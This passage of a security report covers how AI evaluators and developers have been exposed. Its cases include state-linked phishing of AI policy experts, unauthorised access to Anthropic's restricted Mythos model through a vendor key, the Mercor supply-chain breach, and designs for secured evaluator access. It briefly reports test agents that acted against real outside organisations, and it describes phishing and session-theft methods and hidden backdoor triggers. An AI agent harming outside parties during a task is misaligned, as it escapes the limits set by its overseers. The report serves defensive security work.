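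Lawmakers in Illinois have also considered compulsory audits. Unlike an evaluator who tests a model, an auditor who checks whether a developer follows its own safety rules has to read internal records, such as unpublished test results and the minutes of meetings where the company decided to release a model. A firm that audited three developers would hold each company's own account of its problems, a collection somewhat like EMA's.

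#### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, is the body that most resembles EMA. It can demand a model's technical documentation, which must cover the model's design, training process and data. For the most capable models, it must also include the developer's own safety tests and their results. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for withholding this material, by up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

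If the documents are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The act lets it request access over the internet or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That provision does not mention weights, although its wording might be broad enough to cover them. Like EMA in 2020, the Commission has a legal duty to keep companies' trade secrets confidential.

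An attacker interested in the AI Office would probably also target the outside experts it appoints, who may work at universities or small companies with weaker security than the office.

### The phishing of AI policy experts in 2026

The closest recent evidence of state interest concerns AI policy experts rather than evaluators. These experts may have draft proposals and private correspondence with officials, but they would not normally have secret test questions or a key to an unreleased model.

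Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes the campaigns to a "China-aligned" group that the email security company calls TA419. The targets worked at American think tanks, universities and law firms, according to Otto's *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (2026). Proofpoint's findings became public on 1 October and were the first public report on the group. Proofpoint traced the group's activity back to at least April 2025, when it was already phishing people in defence and foreign policy in the United States and Japan.

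#### How the attackers worked

The attackers sent the first emails of the summer campaign on 8 July 2026, posing as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They later posed as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), they invited people to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls and supply chains.

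TA419's first emails contained no malicious link, so mail servers had much less to detect than in the Haier emails of 2020. Those carried a fake login page as an attachment, which a mail server could have blocked. Anyone who replied to TA419 had already accepted that the sender was real.

Those who replied received a shortened link, which led through other websites to a page resembling a shared folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. When they tried to open a document, a fake login window appeared. The attackers' software passed everything the victims typed to Microsoft's servers, which accepted the password and the two-step verification code because both were genuine.

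After a successful login, Microsoft gives the browser a session cookie, which shows that the user has already logged in. The software was designed to copy this cookie, which would let the attackers use the account without the password or a new code until the session ended. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* reports that the software also ticked "Keep me signed in" to make the session last longer.

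EMA's intruders reportedly registered their own phone to get past two-step verification. TA419 had to trick each victim into logging in but did not need to intercept anyone's email beforehand. An evaluator without EMA's weakness could still be vulnerable to TA419's method, unless its staff used a login that works only on the genuine site, such as a passkey.

In February, the group had used a different identity, posing as a senior Anthropic employee to write to an AI policy analyst at a think tank. It asked in the subject line for feedback on the "Military Integration of Claude", a controversial topic at the time. An evaluator could easily receive a similar message, since its staff email developers about sensitive matters every week.

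#### Who received the emails, and what happened

The July campaign targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That number covers only the targets Proofpoint knew about, so the total may be higher. Proofpoint did not name the targets but said they included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy.

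Reuters identified one target as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He said the invitation from "Parker" felt "slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in the field about it and realised the sender was an impostor. Parker herself told Reuters that Engler was one of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July.

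The only publicly known result is therefore a failure. Otto notes that Proofpoint's report does not say whether the attackers got into any accounts.

#### Was it China?

Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, its internet infrastructure and its choice of targets, which matched Chinese intelligence priorities. In its summary, Reuters doesn't say how much weight Proofpoint gave each.

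The public details of the tools are weak evidence of who was behind the attack. The fake login window came from Frameless BitB, a program anyone can download, and the group registered and hid its websites through widely used commercial services. The module it added to track each victim's login is more distinctive. If the same module appeared in other campaigns, that would help show that one group ran them, but linking that group to China would still require other evidence.

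The targets are better evidence. An ordinary criminal would have little use for an expert's views on export controls, and the group's interests in Japan, defence, energy and now AI policy fit those of a Chinese intelligence service. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* quotes Proofpoint analyst Mark Kelly calling the AI targets "an extension of that remit rather than a departure from it". But other governments also want to know what the United States will do about AI, and a group working for one of them could target many of the same people.

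The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and China has long denied conducting cyberespionage. Parker thought the allegation made sense, but she was judging the motive and had no technical evidence to add.

Some reporters were less careful than Proofpoint. Otto writes that Proofpoint did not directly link the activity to the Chinese government, but Greig (2026), in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, introduces it as the work of an allegedly "government-backed" group. The headline also mentions AI firms, although according to the article the people targeted worked for universities, think tanks and law firms. A reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that China had attacked AI developers or their evaluators.

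Proofpoint thought the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". That makes the campaign more relevant to government institutes than to private testing companies. A spy interested in a government's plans for AI rules could learn a lot from the emails of an institute that advises ministers, even if the institute held no models.

### SweetSpecter, 2024

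An earlier campaign, in May 2024, targeted people closer to the technology. The attacker used a free email account to send AI-themed messages with a zip file attached. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently with a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. Proofpoint called the group behind the campaign UNK_SweetSpecter, using the prefix "UNK_" for activity it has not yet observed often enough to give a permanent name.

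In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter had targeted some of its employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes how the attackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Opening the contents would have displayed a list of apparent ChatGPT error messages while installing a program called SugarGh0st RAT in the background. The program could take screenshots, copy data and carry out the attackers' commands.

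OpenAI said its security systems stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate inboxes. The attackers also wrote to personal accounts, which a company usually can't monitor, and OpenAI was less clear about what happened to those messages. It described the campaign as a set of failed attempts.

There was moderate evidence that the group was Chinese. The security company Cisco Talos had found signs that SugarGh0st's operators spoke Chinese, and Proofpoint found similar signs in earlier campaigns. Proofpoint said it had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. OpenAI called the group "a suspected China-based adversary", relying on an assessment from an unnamed source. That source may have been Proofpoint, which supplied OpenAI's picture of the email, so the two accounts may not be independent.

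OpenAI found and banned ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the phishing campaign. Their users had asked about software vulnerabilities and about file names that would keep attachments from being blocked. OpenAI did not think its models had given them abilities they could not have got from public sources.

Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. It noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 about American plans to limit Chinese access to such technology. The coincidence is weak evidence, because Proofpoint first observed the zip file on the day of the report, and a group needs time to choose targets and prepare tools.

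ITPro describes the 2024 campaign as similar to TA419's, but gives no evidence that the same people ran both. The campaigns used different tools and targeted people with different jobs. Together they suggest that hackers aligned with China have wanted to read the email of people who build AI and people who advise on how to govern it. Evaluators work closely with both groups, so they are a plausible next target.

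### No confirmed state intrusion at an evaluator

As of early December 2026, public reporting contains no confirmed case of a state breaking into an AI safety or security institute or a private AI evaluator. The two phishing campaigns are the closest cases, and neither has a publicly known victim.

The lack of a confirmed case is only limited evidence that evaluators are safe. Spies try to stay hidden, as EMA's intruders reportedly did for more than a month. Private evaluators may also have little reason to announce a break-in, since their business depends on developers trusting them with secrets.

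Public reports of a breach might also not mention the AI institute whose information was stolen. AISI is part of a ministry, so its correspondence could be in a stolen mailbox that is described only as the government's. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the US commerce secretary's emails. Her department set up the American institute a few months later. If the institute had already existed, the hackers might have found emails about its work without targeting it.

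Several evaluators had security incidents in 2026 that were caused by the models they were testing. In July, agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything (Help Net Security, *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026). At Irregular, a misconfiguration left a supposedly closed test environment open to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised outside systems. The company declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). These incidents show weaknesses in how evaluators contain the models they test, and there is no sign that a state was involved. AISI paused its riskiest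 cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening its controls with the NCSC's help (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

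## How AI suppliers and contractors have exposed developers

Besides evaluators, the outsiders with access to an AI developer's models include companies it pays to write training examples, rate answers and supply software. In April 2026, a group of enthusiasts used access from one such company to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. No report has connected the group with a government.

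### Outsiders reach a restricted model

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, according to The Next Web. It offered access through Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations look for weaknesses in their own systems before criminals had a similar tool. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) lists Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the partners, along with about 40 other organisations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's evaluator, reportedly had access too, but no report connects it with the unauthorised access that followed.

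On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly since. The reporters relied on one unnamed person and on documentation they saw. According to SiliconANGLE, the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it does not show how they gained access, which depends on the source's word.

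The next day, Anthropic told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its "third-party vendor environments", meaning systems that an outside company uses to work with Anthropic's models (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It had found no breach beyond that environment and no damage to its own systems. At this stage, Anthropic had not confirmed the group's account of what it had done.

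Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's article at length, including the source's description of the method. The group met on the chat platform Discord to look for information about unreleased models. It used bots to search unsecured websites for details that AI companies had posted by mistake or without much thought. One member already had permission to use some Anthropic models through contract work evaluating them for another company. The group then made "an educated guess" about Mythos's online location, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. According to the source, a breach at the training-data company Mercor had revealed that format.

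The source said the group wanted to play with new models and did not want to cause damage. Its members gave Mythos simple tasks, such as building websites, and avoided questions about hacking so that Anthropic would not notice them. The source also claimed the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic has not confirmed this in any account of the case.

The access ended within three weeks of the announcement. Two days after Bloomberg's article, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) repeated Bloomberg's statement that the group could still get in. By 28 April, Anthropic had reported that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns of this kind, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC). The centre was relaying Anthropic's statement and had not investigated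 for itself.

Reports of the case differ on some details. Cal-CSIC counts three people and dates the model's release to 14 April, a week later than The Next Web does. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* describes a different route, through shared accounts and keys belonging to companies that test networks for weaknesses. Anthropic's later description of the case is a better guide, and it mentions neither these companies nor their accounts.

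### Anthropic's account in August

Anthropic discussed the subject again in its second Risk Report, dated 14 August according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security findings. After an outside tip in April, the company found that a small number of contractors working for its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a kind of secret key that evaluators also use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Data labellers write examples for a model to learn from, or judge its answers. The contractors used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work, and this access remained possible for several weeks.

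This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported, because the month, the contractors and the model all match. The two explanations are also compatible. The key would have let the group in, and the guess about the location would have told them which model to ask for. But Anthropic's version explains more clearly what went wrong, since it refers to a flaw in the system and not just to a contractor who shared a login.

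The vendor in the Mythos case was a data-labelling company. News reports described a contractor who "evaluated" Anthropic's models, but people at such companies do this by comparing answers and marking the better one, not by testing for dangerous capabilities. The case therefore provides little evidence about how well AI evaluators protect their access.

Anthropic also found that for eleven months it had not applied the filters that block help with biological weapons on the same contractor platforms. Contractors had 133 million chats with its models without those filters. In its second Risk Report, quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that the first, in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. The missing filters would have made a stolen contractor account more useful to an attacker,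 though they were not themselves a breach.

In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, and about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Among other changes, they cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data. The contractors' route to Mythos was open during the same month. A developer can make its own network much more secure and still have a weakness in the tools it provides for suppliers.

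### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data for AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the three-year-old company had a valuation of $10 billion, and its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It resembles a contract manufacturer that works for several rival vaccine makers.

The attack began with LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. In March 2026, attackers used login details stolen from one of the library's maintainers to publish two malicious versions on PyPI, a public site where programmers download such libraries. These versions stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. They were available for only about 40 minutes, according to Particle.news' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM Supply-Chain Breach*, but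 many companies' systems download updates automatically, so malicious code can spread even in that short a time. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

Researchers think a criminal group called TeamPCP probably poisoned the library. A different group, Lapsus$, claimed the theft from Mercor and offered about 4 terabytes of data for sale. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says Lapsus$ targeted Mercor deliberately, which seems to conflict with Mercor's claim that it was one victim among thousands. Both could be right if the malicious code collected logins wherever it was installed and someone then picked out the most valuable ones. Some summaries confuse the two groups' roles. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI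 incidents, attributes a breach of "thousands of firms" to Lapsus$, although that number refers to the LiteLLM attack.

It is less certain what the thieves took than how they got in. Mercor confirmed a breach, and Fortune reported that it may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The claim that the files included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects was unconfirmed at the time. A class action over the breach covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), so the thieves seem to have taken a lot of personal data. Tom's Hardware mentions job applicants' profiles among the data.

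Meta suspended its projects with Mercor after the breach, which left some contractors, who had no say in Mercor's security, unable to log their hours. OpenAI kept working with Mercor but investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*. Anthropic also investigated. Meta's pause prevented further losses through Mercor but couldn't recover the files already taken.

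A data supplier may be a better target for a commercial spy than an evaluator is, because the developer tells the supplier which skills to improve and what counts as a good answer. A competitor could copy those instructions without stealing the model. The instructions are the closest equivalent in these cases to a vaccine's manufacturing specification, though a data supplier normally sees only its own part of the training.

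### A way in through business software

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that outside researchers at an organisation called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026. The agents got in through third-party software, without a contractor's account or a poisoned library, and took less than 12 hours to find a way in.

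Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had seen some sales, human resources and IT data, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary. The data included meeting notes, job offers, pay details and Slack messages. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed the access the same day.

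The researchers' intentions make this the least harmful of the cases, but a hostile intruder could have used the same material. Pay details and job offers show which employees a rival might recruit, and meeting notes from a sales team can reveal what large customers are planning. Slack messages can help an intruder impersonate employees, because they show how colleagues write to one another and what they are working on. Anthropic's assurance about source code and weights doesn't cover these risks.

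### How one loss helps with the next

Taken together, the reports describe a chain from LiteLLM to Mythos. The evidence for its links varies.

| Where | What outsiders obtained | How it could help with the next step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A maintainer's login | Publishing code that steals passwords and keys | Widely reported; Mercor confirmed that the attack affected it |
| Mercor | Company data, perhaps including customers' | Learning how Anthropic names or locates its models | Bloomberg's source only |
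| Data-labelling vendors | An API key | Using models outside the contractors' assigned work | Anthropic's August report |
| Anthropic | Use of Mythos Preview | None reported | Live demonstration; Anthropic's August report |

No single group is known to have planned the whole chain. The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM probably wanted logins to sell or exploit, and the Discord group used information that others had stolen. Such chains are therefore hard to predict. Mercor could not have known in March that its files would help someone look for a model Anthropic had not yet announced.

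Stolen information helps by reducing the number of guesses. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's online address consists of its name and a release date. Someone who knows this format and expects a release within a certain 60-day period has to try at most 60 addresses. If the address ended in ten random letters and digits instead, there would be:

36¹⁰ ≈ 3,700,000,000,000,000 possibilities

A server should check whether the person holding the key may use a particular model, even if that person has found its address. The contractors used models outside their work, which suggests that this check was missing or that they had got around it, so their key mattered more than their guess at the address.

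The group may not have needed the files stolen from Mercor to find Mythos. Its bots were already searching for carelessly published details, and a contractor with permission to use earlier models might have known what those models' addresses looked like. If the group didn't need the files, protecting Mercor would not have protected the model. The breach still seriously harmed the people whose data it exposed.

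Developers also have to consider how many organisations could let an outsider in. David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access to Mythos, so a leak was "bound to happen". His point can be put as a formula. If each of *n* organisations has the same chance *p* of a failure, then:

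chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 40 organisations each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, Lindner's reasoning gives a chance of about 33 per cent that at least one will fail. The reasoning is sound within limits, but the route in this case ran through data-labelling vendors, which a count of Glasswing partners would have left out. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but shared software such as LiteLLM can expose many suppliers on the same day, much as one attack on eResearchTechnology slowed trials for several drug companies.

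A supplier's name can be as useful to an attacker as its logins. The phishers who targeted the vaccine cold chain used Haier's name but, as far as anyone knows, didn't break into Haier. They needed each recipient to believe them. The group that reached Mythos had a working key, so it didn't need to deceive any employee, and no one had a suspicious email to check.

The Mercor files could make the older trick of impersonation more convincing. A phisher who knew which specialist had worked on which project could write to that person about a real assignment or an overdue payment, or write to an AI developer as a named project manager at Mercor. This is an inference from the kind of data involved; none of the accounts describes such emails. Calling a known number would still catch an impostor if the supplier's phones and directories could be trusted after the breach.

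### What hobbyists and criminals reveal about states

Lindner drew a stronger conclusion from the Mythos case. If "some random Discord online forum" could get in, he told Quiroz-Gutierrez, then China had already done so. He offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion. The group proved that a route existed, but whether a state used it is a separate question:

chance that a state used the route = chance that a route existed × chance that a state used it, if it existed

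Suppose an assessor had put the first figure at 20 per cent and the second at 10 per cent before the news broke, giving an answer of 2 per cent. Once the group demonstrated its access, the first figure became 100 per cent and the answer rose to 10 per cent. These invented numbers show why the news should worry a developer without convincing it that a state got in. Lindner's argument works only if the second figure is also close to 100 per cent.

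There are reasons to think it isn't negligible. Anthropic described Mythos as "a model capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers". An intelligence service could pay a contractor for access or have someone apply for the job, and neither requires much technical skill. The service could also have hidden its use of the model as the hobbyists did, by asking for ordinary programming work.

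There are other reasons to doubt that a state used this route. It was open for only several weeks, so a state would have had to find it quickly or already have someone in place. It gave access to the model's answers but not its weights, which would be worth far more to a government that wanted to run the model itself without being watched. Using Mythos to plan attacks would also have meant asking it about hacking, which the Discord group avoided because they expected Anthropic to notice.

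The lack of reported state use is weak evidence either way. Anthropic learned of the contractors from an outside tip, so its monitoring may have missed other careful users. Once it knew about the flaw, it could search its records for every key obtained that way and every model those keys had opened. If that search found no other misuse, it would be much better evidence than the absence of an alarm. Anthropic's statement in April that it had no other access concerns may rest on a search like this, but the public accounts contain no explanation of how the company reached that conclusion.

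The Mercor breach should be judged differently because Lapsus$ was offering the data for sale. A state could have bought the files without attacking anyone. It might have used an intermediary, and the sellers might not have known who the buyer was. Nobody has identified a government buyer, but a developer whose instructions were among the files should plan as if a capable rival will read them.

In 2020, intruders reached US federal agencies through a poisoned update from the software company SolarWinds, an operation the US government blamed on Russian intelligence. This is direct evidence that a state, not just criminals, has used software updates as a route of attack, although not against an AI developer. The intruders remained hidden for months, whereas the malicious versions of LiteLLM lasted 40 minutes. A state that wanted to stay inside an AI supplier would probably choose fewer victims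 and work more quietly than TeamPCP did.

An intruder's skill is also becoming a less reliable sign of who sent them. Investigators have often treated a fast or complicated intrusion as evidence of a well-funded team. After Cathedral's agents found a way into Anthropic's business systems in half a day, investigators also have to consider that a few people with an AI model could be responsible.

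## How to give outsiders access while limiting what a breach can expose

The contractors who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission had a key that opened models outside their assigned work. A developer can't prevent every theft at an outside organisation, but it can limit what each organisation has to lose. The work goes in this order:

1. List what each third party needs.
2. Choose the form of access.
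3. Secure the registration of devices and the logins.
4. Limit what the third party keeps, and for how long.
5. Agree on how quickly each side must report a breach.
6. Rehearse a leak.

The early steps save work later because an evaluator that never receives a document doesn't have to protect it, delete it or report its theft.

### What each third party needs

A third party's access should depend on the question it has to answer. An evaluator running a cybersecurity test mainly needs to send the model requests and read the answers, while a safety auditor needs company records and may never use the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that evaluators request only what a particular test requires, and that developers build systems from which it is hard to extract anything more.

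A report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, rates the harm a thief could do with each kind of access. It rates permission to change a model's weights as the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Knowledge of the training data would greatly help a rival build a similar model. Sending requests and reading evaluation results carry the lowest overall risk. The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from a count of incidents, and the report describes them as indicative.

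The non-profit evaluator METR sorts its data into four categories by sensitivity, which it describes in an account of two security incidents (METR, 2026). The least sensitive is published material, followed by unpublished work on public models. The third category covers the outputs of private models, the keys to those models, and keys to models without their usual safeguards. The most sensitive category covers developers' secrets, such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents. A developer could use similar categories to record what each third party receives, who there may see it and when the access ends.

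The list has to match what the third party stores. In May 2026, a flaw in METR's public website made it possible to search a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to cover only public models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR found no sign that anyone had read the sensitive outputs, but a developer relying on METR's categories would not have known the database contained them.

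### Four forms of access

Researchers usually classify access by its depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or permission to fine-tune it (train it further) on the evaluator's own examples. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers resources other than the model itself.

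Where evaluators work matters as much as how deep their access is. An evaluator can study a model's weights on someone else's computer without holding a copy that a thief could take.

#### Remote queries

Most outside testing works through remote queries. Someone who steals the evaluator's key can use the model until the developer cancels the key, and can keep any answers the evaluator has stored.

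An evaluator can find out that a model does something dangerous, but it can't establish that the model never will. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) points out that nobody can efficiently sample the vast range of possible inputs. The results therefore depend on how skilfully the evaluator draws out the model's abilities. Grey-box access gives the evaluator more ways to attack the model, but it may also let the evaluator, or anyone who steals its login, work out details of the model's design.

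The evaluator depends on the developer to run the model, so it has to trust that the version it tests is the one the developer will release. The developer may also be able to read the private test questions in its own records. It can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator usually can't check whether it has deleted them.

#### Work on the developer's premises

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, including office space and company hardware, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other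 companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

If the documents stay on Anthropic's computers, a thief who breaks into METR will find at most the team's notes and drafts. METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects. But a thief who takes over one of the six accounts inside Anthropic could read nearly as much as an employee can.

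The evaluators can investigate the company's conduct as well as its models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes investigating incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Remote queries can't replace the interviews or the training records.

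In return, the evaluators give up some independence. The company owns their computers, can record what they open and decides who comes in. The evaluators may also become reluctant to criticise people they see every day. The right to publish partly makes up for this. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

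Commercial ties can compromise an evaluator wherever it works. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". The METR arrangement shows that it is feasible for a small team at one company. Extending it to dozens of evaluators would be much harder, because each would need desks, equipment and staff at every developer.

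#### A secured shared environment

In a shared environment, the model runs on protected computers and the evaluator sends its testing programs there. Tlaie and Farrell call access "de facto white-box" if it lets an evaluator run any process on a model without copying the model's parameters. The evaluator could, for example, examine the model's gradients, which show how strongly small changes in the input affect the output. Unusual gradients can point to a hidden phrase that makes the model misbehave. An evaluator who could only send remote queries would have to guess that phrase.

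The model's weights can sit in a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that other programs on the same machine can't read. A filter lets out scores and charts but not the weights. A thief with the evaluator's login could run tests and read the permitted results. To steal the weights, the thief would have to break the enclave's isolation or get them past the filter in small pieces disguised as results.

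In June 2026, the European standards body ETSI released TS 104 033, a set of security requirements for the computers on which organisations train and run AI models (SecurityWorldMarket (2026)). It calls for protecting models in storage, in transit and during processing, storing logs securely, and isolating users who share the same AI chips, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. Two evaluators working in the same environment would need that isolation to keep their test questions from each other. But a platform could meet these security requirements while giving evaluators too little access to learn anything.

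Whoever operates the environment decides which programs may run and which results may leave. If the developer operates it, the developer can delay or block an inconvenient test. A government institute could operate it, but then the institute would hold the weights and become a target. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes solid academic agreement that secure infrastructure can support deeper scrutiny, and a gap between what is possible and what developers and evaluators have put in place.

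#### A copy held by the evaluator

An evaluator with its own copy of the model can run any test it has the computing power for, without the developer watching. This arrangement preserves the most independence, but the evaluator still needs the developer's records to learn how the company trained the model or why the company released it.

If outsiders have a copy of a model, a thief could steal the whole model from them, and nobody could revoke the stolen copy. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model without restricting access to the underlying software and weights. The full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the exposure to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

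| Form of access | What a thief could take | What the evaluator can check | Independence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | Use of the model until the developer cancels the key; stored answers | Dangerous abilities and safeguards, but rarely their causes | The developer runs the model and may see the tests |
| Developer's premises | The evaluator's notes; internal documents, through a hijacked account | Training, incidents and company decisions | The developer controls equipment, entry and some redactions |
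| Secured shared environment | Testing programs and permitted results; weights if the isolation fails | The model's internal workings, including hidden triggers | The operator decides what runs and what leaves |
| Copy held by the evaluator | The whole model, permanently | Almost anything about the model, but not the company's decisions | Little, once the copy has arrived |

Remote queries are a sensible start for most tests of dangerous capabilities. If the answers leave a question that evaluators can settle only by examining the model's internal workings, a shared environment is safer than giving them a copy of the weights. Working on the developer's premises suits questions about how the company behaves. Providing a copy makes sense mainly when the developer is about to publish the weights anyway, because a theft would then expose them only a few weeks early.

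### Registration, logins and keys

The intruders who breached EMA reportedly found a registration token in an email, so evaluators and developers should hand over such tokens in person or on a video call. Staff should log in with passkeys or physical security keys. ITPro reports that Proofpoint recommended this kind of login after the TA419 phishing campaign. METR (2026) writes that its central login system allows only these methods, and that most services also block devices it hasn't approved.

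These measures protect people's accounts, but programs use API keys to access models, and a key works for anyone who has it. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server. A flaw in an app written with AI silently switched off the app's login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An intruder asked an agent for its key and then used public models for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits.

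METR overlooked the theft because large evaluations often produce heavy traffic and odd error messages. The developer had given METR free credits, so no bill arrived, and that kind of key couldn't have a spending limit. The stolen key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. If the key had worked on an unreleased model, the thief could have collected a great many answers for distillation during the three weeks the theft went unnoticed.

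Developers are better placed than evaluators to limit this damage. They can issue a separate key for each evaluation, restrict it to one model and the evaluator's own network, and cap the number of requests. Hurel and colleagues recommend that access expire automatically and that both sides look for dormant accounts. A cap that is too low will interrupt real tests, so developers and evaluators could set it after a trial run and name someone who can raise it the same day.

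### What the evaluator keeps

Hammersmith Medicines Research lost volunteers' records that were up to 20 years old, and an evaluator can build up a similar archive of transcripts from past tests. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data, and written rules for how they store transcripts and how long they keep them.

An evaluator that deletes everything can't defend its findings or repeat the analysis if someone discovers a mistake. It could keep the report, the scores and the testing programs, move the full transcripts to offline storage once the report is out, and delete them on an agreed date unless a dispute is still open. The developer could store the transcripts instead, but the evaluator would then have to ask a company it had criticised for the evidence. In that case, the evaluator should at least keep a digital fingerprint of each file so that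 it can check whether the file has been changed.

While a project is under way, METR lets only the researchers involved see a private model's answers. METR also gives the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and makes a restricted copy of its own software for each evaluation. An intruder who took over one researcher's account would therefore see only that researcher's projects. The codename helps less if the intruder can read transcripts, because a model's answers may reveal which company made it.

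### Breach notice

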